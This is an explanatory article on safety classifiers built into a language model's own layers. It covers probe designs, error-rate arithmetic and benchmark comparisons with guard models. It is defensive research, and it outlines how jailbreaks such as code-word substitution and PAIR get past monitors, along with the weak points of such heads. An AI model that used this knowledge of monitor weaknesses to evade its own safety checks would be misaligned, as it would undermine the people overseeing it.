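# Safety classifier heads that share a language model's layers: how self-assessment works and where it fails

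## What a text generator and a safety classifier can share

A safety classifier scores how likely a piece of text is to be harmful. Companies that offer large language models, the systems behind chatbots, run such classifiers to catch harmful text that a model's own training fails to stop. The main worry is jailbreaks, prompts written to make a model produce what its developers trained it to refuse. The classifier can be a second model that reads only text, or a small component on top of the language model that reuses computation the model has already done. The developer can also add nothing and ask the model to judge its own answer. Reuse saves a lot of computation but makes the classifier rely on the model it checks. How much that matters depends on what the two share.

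### Tokens, layers and heads

The language model that writes the text (the generator) handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. In each layer, a step called attention mixes information from other tokens into each vector, and another step transforms each vector separately. The vector that a layer produces for a token is that token's hidden state, or activation. In LLaMA-3.1-8B, a model with eight billion weights (the numbers that training adjusts), a hidden state holds 4,096 numbers. Training determined what these numbers represent, based on what helped the model predict text.

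The final hidden state goes to an output head. In an ordinary text generator, this is the language-model head, a linear layer that scores every token in the vocabulary. A softmax then turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. The system draws a token from that distribution, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

Nothing prevents an engineer from putting a second head on the same hidden state. The simplest classification head is a weighted sum:

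p(harmful) = σ(w · h + b)

Here h is the hidden state, w is a vector of learned weights of the same length, b is a single learned number, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) maps the result to a number between 0 and 1. On LLaMA-3.1-8B, w and b together contain 4,097 learned numbers. *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) uses a slightly larger head, a small neural network. To train it, the researchers first pass every prompt through LLaMA and store the final hidden state of the last token. They then fit the head to the stored vectors and their labels, harmful or harmless, without using LLaMA again.

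Even larger heads are small compared with the model. The head in *SafeSpec* (2026) halves the length of the hidden state and then reduces it to one score. It has about 13 million weights on a 32-billion-weight model and about 33 million on a 70-billion-weight one, under 0.05% of the model's size in both cases.

The tokens that feed into h determine what a head can detect. In an encoder-decoder model, one stack of layers, the encoder, processes the prompt, and a second stack, the decoder, writes the answer using the encoder's output. The prompt is complete before any writing starts, so each token's hidden state in the encoder can draw on tokens to its right as well as to its left. The answer never passes through the encoder, so a head there can score only the prompt, while a head on the decoder has access to both. *DIRECTOR* (Arora, Shuster and colleagues, 2022) puts the classification head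 on the decoder, beside the language-model head. Its dialogue-safety model has 22 encoder layers and only 2 decoder layers.

A decoder-only model, the usual design for chatbots now, uses a single stack of layers to process the prompt and then its own answer. A causal mask hides later tokens from earlier ones, so the hidden state at the last token of the prompt reflects only the prompt, while the one at the fortieth token of the answer reflects the prompt and forty tokens of answer. The same head can therefore serve as a prompt classifier or judge the answer in light of its prompt, depending on which hidden state the developer gives it. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) calls the second kind an exchange classifier. The mask also reduces the computation needed to check an answer as it is written. Earlier hidden states never change when a new token arrives,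 so the system computes only the newest one, whereas a classifier that lets earlier tokens draw on later ones would have to process the whole text again at each step.

A classifier built on the generator's layers does not necessarily process everything the generator writes. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues restricted all their classifiers to the prompt, partly because input tokens make up the vast majority of the tokens a deployed model processes. A classifier that processes only the answer can also miss harmful content. In tests that Cunningham, Wei and colleagues describe, attackers got a model to refer to chemical reagents as "food flavorings", which looks innocent without the instructions.

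### Four arrangements, and what "entangled" means

The designs in use differ in whether the classifier uses the generator's weights, reads the generator's activations, works from the same context, and was trained with the same signal.

| Arrangement | Weights | Activations | Context | Training signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifier | Not shared, though both models may descend from one base model | Not shared | Text only: prompt, answer or both | Separate, though labels may come from a related model |
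| Head on frozen layers | Generator's layers shared; the head's own weights are extra | Shared | Shared, up to the token where the head reads | Separate: only the head learns from the safety labels |
| Head trained jointly with the generator | Shared, and both tasks change them | Shared | Shared, up to the token where the head reads | Shared: both losses update the same layers |
| Verbal self-judgement | All shared, including the language-model head | Shared if the question follows in the same conversation | The conversation plus a question, or a fresh prompt with the text pasted in | Shared: one training history lies behind answer and verdict |

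A probe, which is a classifier head trained on a model's frozen layers, can still learn from labels produced by a relative of that model. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues trained a probe on the activations of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, using as labels the probabilities from a classifier they had fine-tuned from the same model. They report similar performance with the yes-or-no labels from their synthetic data pipeline. But in the earlier work by Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, Claude models wrote the synthetic examples, so those labels don't come from an unrelated source either.

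Joint training goes further, because the safety labels reach into the generator. In *DIRECTOR* the loss, the quantity that training pushes down, is

L = L_LM + γ · L_class

where L_LM measures how badly the model predicts ordinary text, L_class measures how badly the second head predicts the labels, and γ sets how much the labels count. Training alternates between batches of plain text and batches of labelled text, and both kinds adjust the whole model. The approach is still current. For *Multi2AV-Safety* (2026), a project on systems that generate audio and video, the researchers trained the language backbone, the language head and the safety heads. *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) adds a linear head to a reasoning model during safety training. Its labels record whether some safe model refuses each query,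 and that safe model can be a reasoning model with its step-by-step reasoning switched off.

In verbal self-judgement, the language model answers a question about whether a text is safe, so it needs no new weights. *Disentangled Safety Adapters Enable Efficient Guardrails and Flexible Inference-Time Alignment* (Krishna, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) tests a version that adds this question as a new turn after the user's query or the model's answer. The model reuses its stored computation for everything before the question, so the judgement adds little computation.

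Some designs don't fit neatly into one row. Krishna and colleagues also build side networks, which are small networks that run beside the generator and read its hidden states at every layer. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues branch off near the top of the model and retrain a copy of the last layer or last few layers as a classifier. Both designs leave the generator unchanged, so for most purposes they belong with the frozen heads, though they have more capacity.

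A classifier is entangled with a generator to the extent that the two share weights, activations, context or training signal. Krishna and colleagues use "entangled" more narrowly, for safety behaviour implemented in the same parameters as everything else the model does. They would call a side network with its own parameters disentangled, even though it still shares activations and context with the generator. The wider definition seems more useful because each kind of sharing can cause a different failure. If developers retrain the generator, a head on its layers receives different vectors, although the head itself has not changed. If the hidden states do not encode a distinction, no head can recover it from them. A misleading prompt can distort the generator's processing and therefore the head's input. Bad labels can train the same mistake into both the generator and the classifier.

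### Thresholds, error rates and rare harms

A classifier gives a score, and somebody has to decide which scores count as harmful. That cut-off is the threshold. Two rates describe what happens at a given threshold:

true positive rate = harmful cases flagged ÷ all harmful cases

false positive rate = harmless cases flagged ÷ all harmless cases

Lowering the threshold can raise the detection rate and the false positive rate but never reduce them, so a detection rate means very little without the matching false positive rate. Researchers commonly set the false positive rate first and then compare detection rates. For instance, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues set thresholds so that a classifier refuses 0.1% of WildChat, a collection of chatbot conversations.

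Researchers can compare classifiers without choosing a threshold by plotting the true positive rate against the false positive rate at every threshold and measuring the area under the curve, the AUROC. It equals the chance that a random harmful case scores above a random harmless one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The AUROC doesn't measure calibration, which is whether, for example, 90% of cases that score 0.9 are harmful. Halving every score would change the calibration but not the AUROC. Most of the area also comes from false positive rates that no company would tolerate. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues consider the AUROC unreliable for that reason and use a version on a logarithmic scale that covers false positive rates from 0.1% to 10%.

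Even small false positive rates matter when harmful exchanges are rare. Suppose a service handles a million exchanges, of which 100 are harmful, and its classifier catches 95% of the harmful ones and flags 0.1% of the harmless ones. It would flag 95 harmful exchanges and about 1,000 harmless ones, so fewer than one flag in eleven would be correct. Catching every harmful exchange would add only five correct flags, while cutting the false positive rate to 0.01% would remove about 900 false ones.

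The balance of true and false alarms depends on the base rate, the share of exchanges that are harmful. If 10,000 of the million exchanges were harmful, the same classifier would produce 9,500 true alarms and 990 false ones, and it would look excellent. Test sets with many harmful examples likewise make a classifier look better than it would where harm is rare.

Figures from deployed systems fall in the range where this matters. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points on 5,000 conversations from Claude.ai. That is 19 conversations, too few for a precise estimate, but the same rate would mean 3,800 per million. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues later measured a flag rate of 0.05%, or 500 per million, on a month of production traffic. Both figures are shares of all traffic, because nobody checks every exchange by hand, but they are close to the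 false positive rate when harm is rare.

### Where the shared design came from

Researchers have long put two heads on one network in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from rewards. A policy head chooses the next action, and a value head estimates how much reward will follow. The heads can share layers because features that help to choose a good action also help to estimate future reward, although the two tasks can interfere with each other.

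Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, adapted the value head to predict the probability that a language model will answer a given question correctly, which they call P(IK), for "I know". They also considered having the model state its confidence in words, but dropped the idea when early experiments showed no major gains.

To make the labels, they sampled 30 answers to each trivia question. If 20 were right, the training data contained 20 copies of the question labeled "I know" and 10 labeled "I don't know". They applied the loss only at the question's last token and fine-tuned the entire model together with the head. P(IK) is therefore closer to a modified copy of the generator. It is not a probe, because the fine-tuning changed the whole model, and it does not fit the joint arrangement neatly, because the labels were based on answers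 the model gave before this fine-tuning.

The 52-billion-parameter version reached an AUROC of 0.864 on new trivia questions. Its P(IK) for a question about which state's rodeo hall of fame dates from 2013 was 18%, and rose to 78% when a Wikipedia article on the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame was placed before the question. On a different task, filling in the missing word of a passage, the AUROC fell to 0.606, and it recovered to 0.853 only when the training data included that task among others.

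Kadavath and colleagues tested whether such a head picks up what its particular model knows or only how hard a question is for any model. They compared two models, A and B, with the same architecture but different training text. A's average P(IK) was 0.463 on questions that only A got right and 0.408 on questions that only B got right. B's averages were 0.477 on the questions only it got right and 0.409 on those only A got right. The researchers then trained heads to predict each model's record, starting from either model. Heads for B's record did better when they started from B than from A (an AUROC of 0.872 against 0.846), but the starting model made no difference for A's record. So the head picks up some information specific to its model, but not much. This result does not transfer directly to safety heads, because harm is a property of the text more than of the model.

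The idea of a generator that checks its own output also came up in connection with an early project at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. *Redwood Research's current project*, a forum post, describes an attempt to stop a story-writing model from ever describing an injury. The team fine-tuned a separate classifier from the text-reading model DeBERTa XL. The classifier scored each continuation, and the system sampled new ones until one passed.

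In one story that the classifier missed, a man aims a gun and pulls the trigger, and the continuation reads, "It had the effect that you'd expect." The generator continued the story as though somebody had been hurt. In another, priests aim deadly spells at a character, and the text adds that they "were successful". The classifier missed this too, but so did the smaller language models the team tried, including its own generator, whose continuations implied that nothing bad had happened. The team did not count misses of this second kind as failures.

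A reader's comment under the post suggested that the generator could also act as the classifier, scoring the text for violence token by token from left to right. Developers could then see which candidate words the model rates as violent, and use the scores to find more violent samples for training. Redwood stayed with a filter. In the paper that Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) published on the project, a classifier still screens the completions that a generator suggests. A head on the generator might well have caught the gunshot, but the priests example would have been much harder because the generator itself had apparently lost track of the story.

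## How a classification head reads the generator's hidden states

A generator produces one hidden state, a vector of thousands of numbers, for every token at every layer. A model with 80 layers computes 80,000 of these vectors for a 1,000-token prompt, and a classification head turns some of them into a single score. The simplest heads use one vector, while the most elaborate use every layer at every token. Bigger heads usually detect more, but how much more depends on what the developer wants to detect.

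### One vector and a weighted sum

The simplest head, p(harmful) = σ(w · h + b), is a logistic regression. Training it means taking one stored hidden state for each labelled text and finding the w and b that minimise

L = −(1/N) Σᵢ [yᵢ log pᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) log(1 − pᵢ)] + λ‖w‖²

Here N is the number of texts, pᵢ is the head's score for text i, and yᵢ is 1 if the text is harmful and 0 if it is harmless. The first term, the cross-entropy, grows steeply as pᵢ approaches the wrong label. The second term, an L2 penalty with strength λ, keeps the weights small so that the head relies less on chance patterns in the training set. After training, w is a direction in the space of hidden states, and the score depends only on how far h lies along it.

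A linear head takes almost no computation to run. Krishna and colleagues count 7,168 arithmetic operations for one on Qwen2.5-7B, or two for each number in the hidden state. The generator needs about seven trillion for a text of 500 tokens. However, the head can only use a distinction that the generator already represents along a single direction, at the layer and token the developer picked.

Developers test different layers to choose which one the head reads. Krishna and colleagues tried every fourth layer of Qwen2.5-7B and kept the best one. In early experiments by Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, linear heads worked well right up to the final layer.

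What the head measures depends on which token's hidden state it reads. Chatbots wrap each user message in a template of fixed tokens, the last few of which open the model's turn. A head can read the last token the user wrote or the last template token before the reply, and it can use information from the whole prompt at either position. In *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026) compared the two positions in 15 models, using prompts that some models refused and others answered. A score that measures only how harmful a prompt is should not predict which models refused it. Scores from the user's last token barely predicted which models refused, whereas scores from the last template token tracked whether each model refused.

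The head at the template token caught 44% of harmful prompts, compared with 32% for the models' own refusals at the same false positive rate. But a prompt that persuades the model not to refuse also tends to lower this head's score, and those are the prompts for which a developer most needs a second check. The researchers counted refusals by searching the replies for stock phrases, so some of the head's extra catches were prompts that the models had refused in other words or hedged on.

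### Averages and moving averages

A head that reads one token relies on the generator to have gathered everything relevant there. The alternative is to use all the tokens. A mean probe first averages the hidden states of a text with T tokens and then applies the same weighted sum:

h̄ = (1/T) Σₜ hₜ

p(harmful) = σ(w · h̄ + b)

Training stays as cheap as before, because each text still contributes a single vector, and every token has some influence on it. In a long text, however, that influence becomes very small. Suppose a head would score 996 tokens of a 1,000-token prompt at 0.05 and four consecutive tokens, where the dangerous request sits, at 0.9. The average score is (996 × 0.05 + 4 × 0.9) ÷ 1,000 = 0.053. A completely harmless prompt would get 0.05, so no usable threshold separates the two. (Strictly, the mean probe averages before it applies σ, which brings the figure down to 0.051.)

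Cunningham, Peng and colleagues deal with this dilution by changing how they apply the head. They train it on averages, as before, but then score each token separately, smooth the scores with an exponential moving average (EMA), and take the highest value:

sₜ = σ(w · hₜ + b)

EMAₜ = α · sₜ + (1 − α) · EMAₜ₋₁, with EMA₀ = 0

final score = the largest EMAₜ in the text

They set α to 0.5, which worked best in preliminary experiments. In the example, the moving average is 0.05 when the dangerous passage begins. The four high-scoring tokens raise it to 0.475, 0.69, 0.79 and 0.85. The final score is therefore 0.85, and it would be the same if the prompt had 100,000 harmless tokens instead of 996.

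Without smoothing, the head would take the highest token score, and one odd token could cause a whole text to be flagged. In the follow-up work, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues give this as their reason for smoothing. With α = 0.5, a lone token at 0.9 raises the average only to 0.475, and the next ordinary token brings it back to 0.26. A smaller α further reduces the effect of a lone token, but a harmful passage must then be longer to produce a high score. At α = 0.1, the four tokens in the example would produce a maximum of only 0.34.

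The EMA probe's weights come from averages, but it applies them to single tokens, whose hidden states vary much more. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues therefore used an L2 penalty a hundred times stronger than for heads that read one fixed token. The probe also uses a running maximum, which never falls, so the chance of a false alarm grows with the length of a harmless prompt.

Whether averaging is a mistake depends on what the head is trained to detect. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) compared six ways of combining tokens at layer 31 of Llama-3.3-70B, which has 80 layers. They wanted to detect conversations in which the model's output could have serious consequences, such as requests for medical advice, whether or not anyone meant harm. They trained the heads on synthetic conversations from GPT-4o and tested them on other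 datasets, most of them written by people.

The plain mean was among the three best designs there. The other two were weighted averages over all tokens. A softmax probe gives more weight to tokens with high scores, and an attention probe learns a second vector that determines how much each token counts. The attention probe performed slightly better than the others overall. Heads that took a maximum, with or without a rolling average, did almost as well on one medical dataset but worse elsewhere. The head on the last token did poorly throughout.

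McKenzie and colleagues suggest that the stakes of a conversation often depend on all of it, so a design that focuses on the most alarming passage loses context. But if a request for weapon instructions is hidden in a long document, the classifier needs to focus on that passage. A developer who doesn't know which case applies could use an attention probe, which can learn to spread its weight across the text or concentrate it on a few tokens. In McKenzie and colleagues' tests, the attention probe needed more training data to perform well than a probe that uses the mean.

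At a false positive rate of 1%, the best of these heads found 43% of the high-stakes conversations, against 55% for the best language model that McKenzie and colleagues used as a separate classifier. They conclude that neither the heads nor most of the separate classifiers could work alone as a monitor that acts on users directly, though a head could select cases for a larger model to examine. Training on as few as 32 labelled examples from the kind of conversation under test noticeably improved the heads, and with more such data they overtook the best separate classifier on AUROC.

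### A question at the end of the prompt

The last token did badly in that comparison, but a developer can change what the last token contains. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues append a question to the prompt and read the hidden state at its end:

p(harmful) = σ(w · h_T + b), where T is the last token of the added question

The suffix probe adds a question after the dialogue about whether it contains information that enables biological harm, a warning that the harmful part may be hidden in fiction or behind code words, and the start of an answer, "The dialog was". Predicting the next word, such as "harmful", should lead the generator's attention layers to collect the relevant evidence from the whole prompt. The classification head then reads the hidden state directly, whereas in a verbal self-judgement the generator's own language-model head produces the verdict.

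Adding the question removes the need for a pooling rule, but it takes more compute than an EMA probe because the generator has to process the extra tokens through all its layers. These tokens contribute nothing to the answer the user receives, and they can delay its first word.

### Retraining the last layer

All the heads so far are weighted sums of vectors that the generator computed to produce text. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues give the classifier some computation of its own by copying the generator's last layer, or its last few, and training the copy to complete "The dialog was" with "harmful" or "not". Unlike a linear head, the retrained layer has its own attention step, so it can attend to the earlier tokens again and learn to pick out information relevant to harm.

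The team compared this design with the mean, EMA and suffix probes and with separate classifiers on one task, detecting prompts that seek help with biological weapons. The training set consisted of about 70,000 synthetic prompts from Claude 3.5 models, half of them harmful. Jailbreak templates, foreign languages or ciphers disguised many of the prompts. Every classifier saw only the prompt and trained on the full set once.

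Around 4,000 of the harmful test prompts were dangerous biological questions disguised in various ways, some of which did not appear in the training data. Another 2,500 came from people who had tried to break an earlier defence and got a harmful response from the model. The harmless prompts included many that sound dangerous, so false positive rates were higher than they would be on ordinary traffic. The separate classifiers belonged to the same model family as the generator, Claude 3 Sonnet, and needed 25%, 9%, 2% or 0.6% of its computation. The ranking below uses the logarithmic AUROC described earlier.

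| Design | Illustrative added computation | Performance compared with separate classifiers |
|---|---|---|
| Mean probe | 0.1% | Below the smallest one (0.6%) |
| EMA probe | 0.1% | Between the 2% and 9% ones |
| Suffix probe | 3% | Between the 2% and 9% ones |
| One retrained layer | 4.25% | About level with the 25% one |

The mean and EMA probes use the same kind of head and training, and differ only in how they combine token scores. Yet the mean probe came last, while the EMA probe did much better than a separate classifier that uses many times the compute. Retraining a single layer did better still, and came quite close to a fully retrained copy of the generator. Retraining 2, 4, 8 or 16 layers brought no clear further gain, since any difference was within the variation between runs.

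On new examples like its training data, the retrained layer was clearly worse than a separate classifier with the same test performance. It did better only on unfamiliar disguises and real attacks. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues think that a layer on top of a large model generalises better because the representations below it are better. If so, tests on data that resembles the training set will tend to understate how well heads on strong generators perform.

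These results have several limits. The compute figures of 0.1% and 4.25% are illustrative, because Anthropic keeps its models' architecture confidential, and outsiders cannot check the true values. The smaller separate classifiers might also have done better with much more training data. Most importantly, nobody attacked the heads directly. The people who wrote the 2,500 attack prompts were targeting Claude 3.5 models guarded by other classifiers, and did not know the heads existed. The researchers say heads could hold up worse than separate classifiers under direct attack, partly because a head is part of the model being attacked.

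### Side networks that read every layer

A retrained last layer still receives its input from a single point near the top of the generator, while side networks take input from every layer. Krishna and colleagues built two kinds of side network. The simpler one is a stack of narrow feed-forward layers, each of which reduces its input to 32 numbers. The larger one is a smaller version of the generator, with hidden states one sixteenth as long, half as many attention heads, and a connection from each of the generator's layers. Before any safety training, they trained this larger network to imitate the generator's predictions on ordinary text, a procedure called distillation.

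The miniature adds less than 1% to the generator's arithmetic. In a test using code that was not built for speed, it added about 5% to the running time.

The researchers compared these networks with a linear head, the generator itself when prompted for a verdict, and two separate classifiers. The small classifier has 25 to 51 million weights, about as many as the side network. The large one is a fine-tuned copy of the generator, which doubles the cost of running the system. The four test sets cover subtle hate speech (ToxiGen), unsafe prompts (AEGIS2.0), unsafe answers (BeaverTails), and summaries that contradict the document they summarise (Summedits). The table gives AUROC, with the miniature as the side network.

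| Generator | Test set | Prompted generator | Linear head | Side network | Small separate classifier | Full-size separate classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | ToxiGen | 0.88 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | AEGIS2.0 | 0.76 | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | BeaverTails | 0.57 | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Summedits | 0.64 | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.61 | 0.88 |
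| Qwen2.5-14B | ToxiGen | 0.85 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | AEGIS2.0 | 0.82 | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | BeaverTails | 0.73 | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.91 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Summedits | 0.71 | 0.81 | 0.88 | 0.62 | 0.88 |
| Mistral-7B | ToxiGen | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| Mistral-7B | AEGIS2.0 | 0.79 | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.94 |
| Mistral-7B | BeaverTails | 0.79 | 0.85 | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.94 |
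| Mistral-7B | Summedits | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.90 | 0.59 | 0.92 |
| Gemma2-9B | ToxiGen | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| Gemma2-9B | AEGIS2.0 | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| Gemma2-9B | BeaverTails | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| Gemma2-9B | Summedits | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.89 | 0.59 | 0.93 |

On BeaverTails, Qwen2.5-7B is barely better than chance when prompted for a verdict, yet a weighted sum of its hidden states reaches 0.90. The hidden states therefore contained information that the prompt did not elicit. The side network reaches 0.93 and the separate 7B classifier 0.91. With 3,000 test cases, a gap that small could come from the details of training.

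The linear head and the small separate classifier are nearly tied on AEGIS2.0 and BeaverTails for most generators, and with Mistral the small classifier does better on both. So for ordinary unsafe prompts and answers, a model with about 25 million weights that reads only text does about as well as a linear head on a model hundreds of times larger. The hidden states give a clear advantage on Summedits, where the small classifier scores near 0.6 with every generator.

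The linear head also falls furthest behind on Summedits. On Mistral it scores 0.62, no better than the prompted generator, while the full-size classifier scores 0.92. The search for a good layer tried only four candidates on Mistral, compared with seven on Qwen2.5-7B, but this can't explain most of the gap, because the narrow feed-forward network reads every layer and still scores only 0.72. The miniature scores 0.90, probably because it has its own attention. To spot a contradiction, a classifier must compare a summary with a document, and a linear head can use that comparison only if the generator has already made it. Qwen's layers seem to contain more of that comparison than Mistral's.

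These conditions favour every trained classifier in the table, because the researchers trained each one on the training split of the dataset they tested it on. The separate classifiers also received an instruction explaining the task, but the heads and side networks did not, because adding one to the prompt would have changed the generator's normal behaviour.

### Heads against guard models

Krishna and colleagues trained their own competitors. Most other studies compare a head with guard models, which are separate safety classifiers that other teams have published. The usual measure is F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged cases that are harmful) with recall (another name for the true positive rate):

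F1 = 2 · precision · recall ÷ (precision + recall)

It describes performance at one threshold only. Like precision, it also depends on how common harmful cases are in the test set.

*ShieldHead* (Xuan, Mao and colleagues, 2025) adds a small multi-layer network that reads the generator's last layer, alongside the language-model head. It scores every token as the text grows, and the score at the final token serves as the verdict on the whole prompt or answer. The researchers trained it on about 38,000 prompt-and-answer pairs from the training data of WildGuard, a guard model, without changing the generator. The loss has terms for the whole prompt, the whole answer and individual tokens. The token term matters mostly for judging unfinished text. The head takes 0.4 milliseconds per token, compared with the 48 milliseconds the model needs to generate one.

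The guard models in the comparison all date from 2024. The figures are F1 scores in percent. The first three columns cover prompts, and the last two cover answers.

| Classifier | XSTest | OpenAI Moderation | ToxicChat | BeaverTails | SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ShieldHead on Gemma2-9B | 95.1 | 76.3 | 66.5 | 80.0 | 88.5 |
| WildGuard, Gemma2-9B version | 93.2 | 72.1 | 65.9 | 82.0 | 83.8 |
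| WildGuard, Mistral-7B version | 94.8 | 72.1 | 67.1 | 84.1 | 84.0 |
| ShieldGemma-9B | 82.6 | 82.1 | 69.4 | 76.0 | 78.0 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 92.0 | 79.8 | 50.4 | 75.5 | 87.4 |

ShieldHead has the best average for both prompts and answers, but on three of the five test sets at least one guard model scores higher. The first two rows make the fairest comparison, because both classifiers start from Gemma2-9B and are trained on WildGuard's data. They differ in that ShieldHead trains only a head, while the other classifier is a separate model, fine-tuned in full. ShieldHead scores higher on four of the five sets in this comparison. It misses 3% of the harmful prompts on XSTest, but 32% on ToxicChat, which collects real requests from users of a chatbot demo.

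The head gains from extra depth. On Llama-3.1-8B, going from one layer to five raised the average F1 from 76.5 to 81.1 on prompts and from 78.7 to 83.7 on answers. The generator's size made less difference. Heads on Gemma2 models with 2 and 27 billion weights differed by less than two points. The effect of switching model families is hard to judge because Xuan and colleagues report two different scores for the Llama-3.1-8B head on SafeRLHF. The lower score, 76.7, puts it 11.8 points behind the head on Gemma2-9B, but the higher one, 86.6, would shrink the gap to about two points.

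*Legilimens* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reads the generator's hidden states at only two positions. It judges the prompt from the state that yields the first word of the answer, and the answer from the state that yields the end-of-text marker. At each position, the generator has already processed all the text being judged, so the compute needed for the check doesn't grow with the text's length. A three-layer network turns the last layer's vector into a score in 0.003 milliseconds. The position used for prompts is the end of the template, where Mishra and colleagues later found that scores follow the model's decision to refuse.

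The team trained one head for each dataset and compared the heads with seven other systems, all from 2024 or earlier, including Llama Guard 2, GPT-4 and BeaverDam-7B. With LLaMA2 as the generator, the heads had the highest accuracy on seven of eight test sets, often by a wide margin. On OIG-Safety, a set of safe and unsafe prompts, the head reached 94.7%, and GPT-4 came second with 79.4%.

Much of that margin probably reflects training data. Each head was tested on the same dataset it had trained on, so it had already learned that dataset's definition of "unsafe", while most of the other systems had not. The exception, BeaverDam-7B, was trained on BeaverTails and beat the head there by 89.5% to 88.1%. The team's highest result, 99.6%, is on a dataset that takes all its unsafe prompts from BeaverTails and all its safe ones from a collection of everyday instructions, so a classifier can do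 well by recognising the source.

Detection varied with the generator on datasets that the heads had not trained on. On HarmBench, a collection of 320 harmful instructions, the detection rate ranged from 59% with Falcon-7B to 91% with ChatGLM3-6B. HarmBench has no harmless prompts, so these figures don't measure false alarms.

Wu and colleagues also ran a small test against adaptive jailbreaks. In one method, PAIR, a language model keeps rewriting a prompt in response to the target's replies. PAIR succeeded on all 50 test requests against an unprotected Vicuna-7B. An ordinary *Legilimens* head cut the success rate to 68%, and a head trained after LLaMA2 had rewritten a fifth of the unsafe training prompts as jailbreaks cut it to 12%. Both heads read the same hidden states, so most of the protection came from the training data.

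Newer work still compares heads with older guard models. *Safety Beyond the Interface* dates from September 2026 but takes its guard-model scores from earlier papers. Its head reaches an F1 of 82.7 on BeaverTails, below WildGuard at 84.4 and BeaverDam-7B at 89.9. On AEGIS2.0, the head has the highest score at 83.5, ahead of WildGuard at 81.9 and Llama Guard 3 at 77.3. As with *Legilimens*, the head was trained on each dataset and scored below BeaverDam on BeaverTails. The evidence suggests that a head can match guard models from 2023 and 2024 with a tiny fraction of their compute, but it doesn't show how heads compare with the best separate classifiers available now.

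### Hidden states against plain text

A head and a guard model differ in size, design and training data, so these comparisons can't show whether the head succeeds because of the hidden states. To isolate that factor, Mishra and colleagues trained classifiers on the same examples and changed only the input. Some classifiers read the hidden states of a generator with up to 32 billion weights. Others read a sentence embedding, a single vector that a small text model computes for the whole prompt. The simplest read only weighted counts of words and word pairs. The test prompts were existing harmful and harmless requests that had been reworded, framed persuasively, or placed inside jailbreak templates.

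At the user's last token, linear heads and small networks did about as well as the classifiers that used sentence embeddings. Latent Guard, an earlier monitor that compares a prompt's hidden states with the average harmful and average harmless ones, did worse than the word counts in all 15 models. The generator's hidden states at this position therefore added little beyond what a small text model could supply. Krishna and colleagues similarly found that linear heads and small separate classifiers nearly tied on AEGIS2.0 and BeaverTails.

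This is harder to reconcile with Anthropic's result, where an EMA probe beat a separate classifier that used 2% of the generator's computation. The two studies differ in many ways, and Anthropic's heads had far more training data than the 200 examples in Latent Guard's original recipe. Anthropic's test prompts also included ciphers and foreign languages, which a large generator can often interpret and a small text model often can't. Summedits also requires more than attention to vocabulary. Hidden states may therefore help most when harm is hard to recognise from the words, and add little otherwise.

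Heads also appear to rely on wording more than their test scores suggest. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026), linear heads flagged 29% to 42% of harmless prompts that sounded harmful. Thresholds set on one dataset also did not carry over to another. A developer who adopts a published head therefore has to recalibrate it and measure its false positive rate on the service's own traffic.

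## Scoring and steering text while it is being written

Chatbots usually display an answer while the generator is still writing it. A classifier that needs the complete answer must either delay the display or score the text after the user has seen it. Streaming classification scores the unfinished text at every new token, so the system can intervene partway through. A head on the generator's layers can do this with little extra compute, but it is hard to train because the labels usually describe whole exchanges.

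### Whole-exchange labels and unfinished text

Suppose two training exchanges share a prompt and an opening paragraph about storing household chemicals. One answer then explains how to make a toxic gas, and the other explains how to clean a bathroom. The label is 1 (harmful) for the first exchange and 0 for the second. The simplest way to train a streaming head is to copy each label to every token of its exchange. The shared paragraph then counts once as harmful and once as harmless, although its hidden states are identical in both. If the head gives the paragraph a score of p, the average cross-entropy is

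−½ log p − ½ log(1 − p)

which is smallest at p = 0.5. If 30% of the training exchanges with this opening had turned harmful, the best score would be 0.3. The paragraph itself is harmless either way, but the head learns to treat it as suspicious, and a threshold low enough to catch subtle harm would flag it.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues avoid this by changing what the training loss rewards. They work with logits. A logit is the weighted sum w · h + b, before σ turns it into a probability. In their probe, h joins the hidden states from all the generator's layers into one long vector. During training they average the logits over a sliding window of M = 16 tokens:

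z̄ₜ = (1/M) Σₖ (w · hₜ₋ₖ + b), for k = 0, …, M − 1

Like the exponential moving average (EMA) in the earlier probes, the window smooths out odd tokens. It does nothing about the misleading labels, however, so the loss also gives each position a weight:

L = Σₜ aₜ · ℓ(y, σ(z̄ₜ))

aₜ = exp(z̄ₜ/τ) ÷ Σₛ exp(z̄ₛ/τ)

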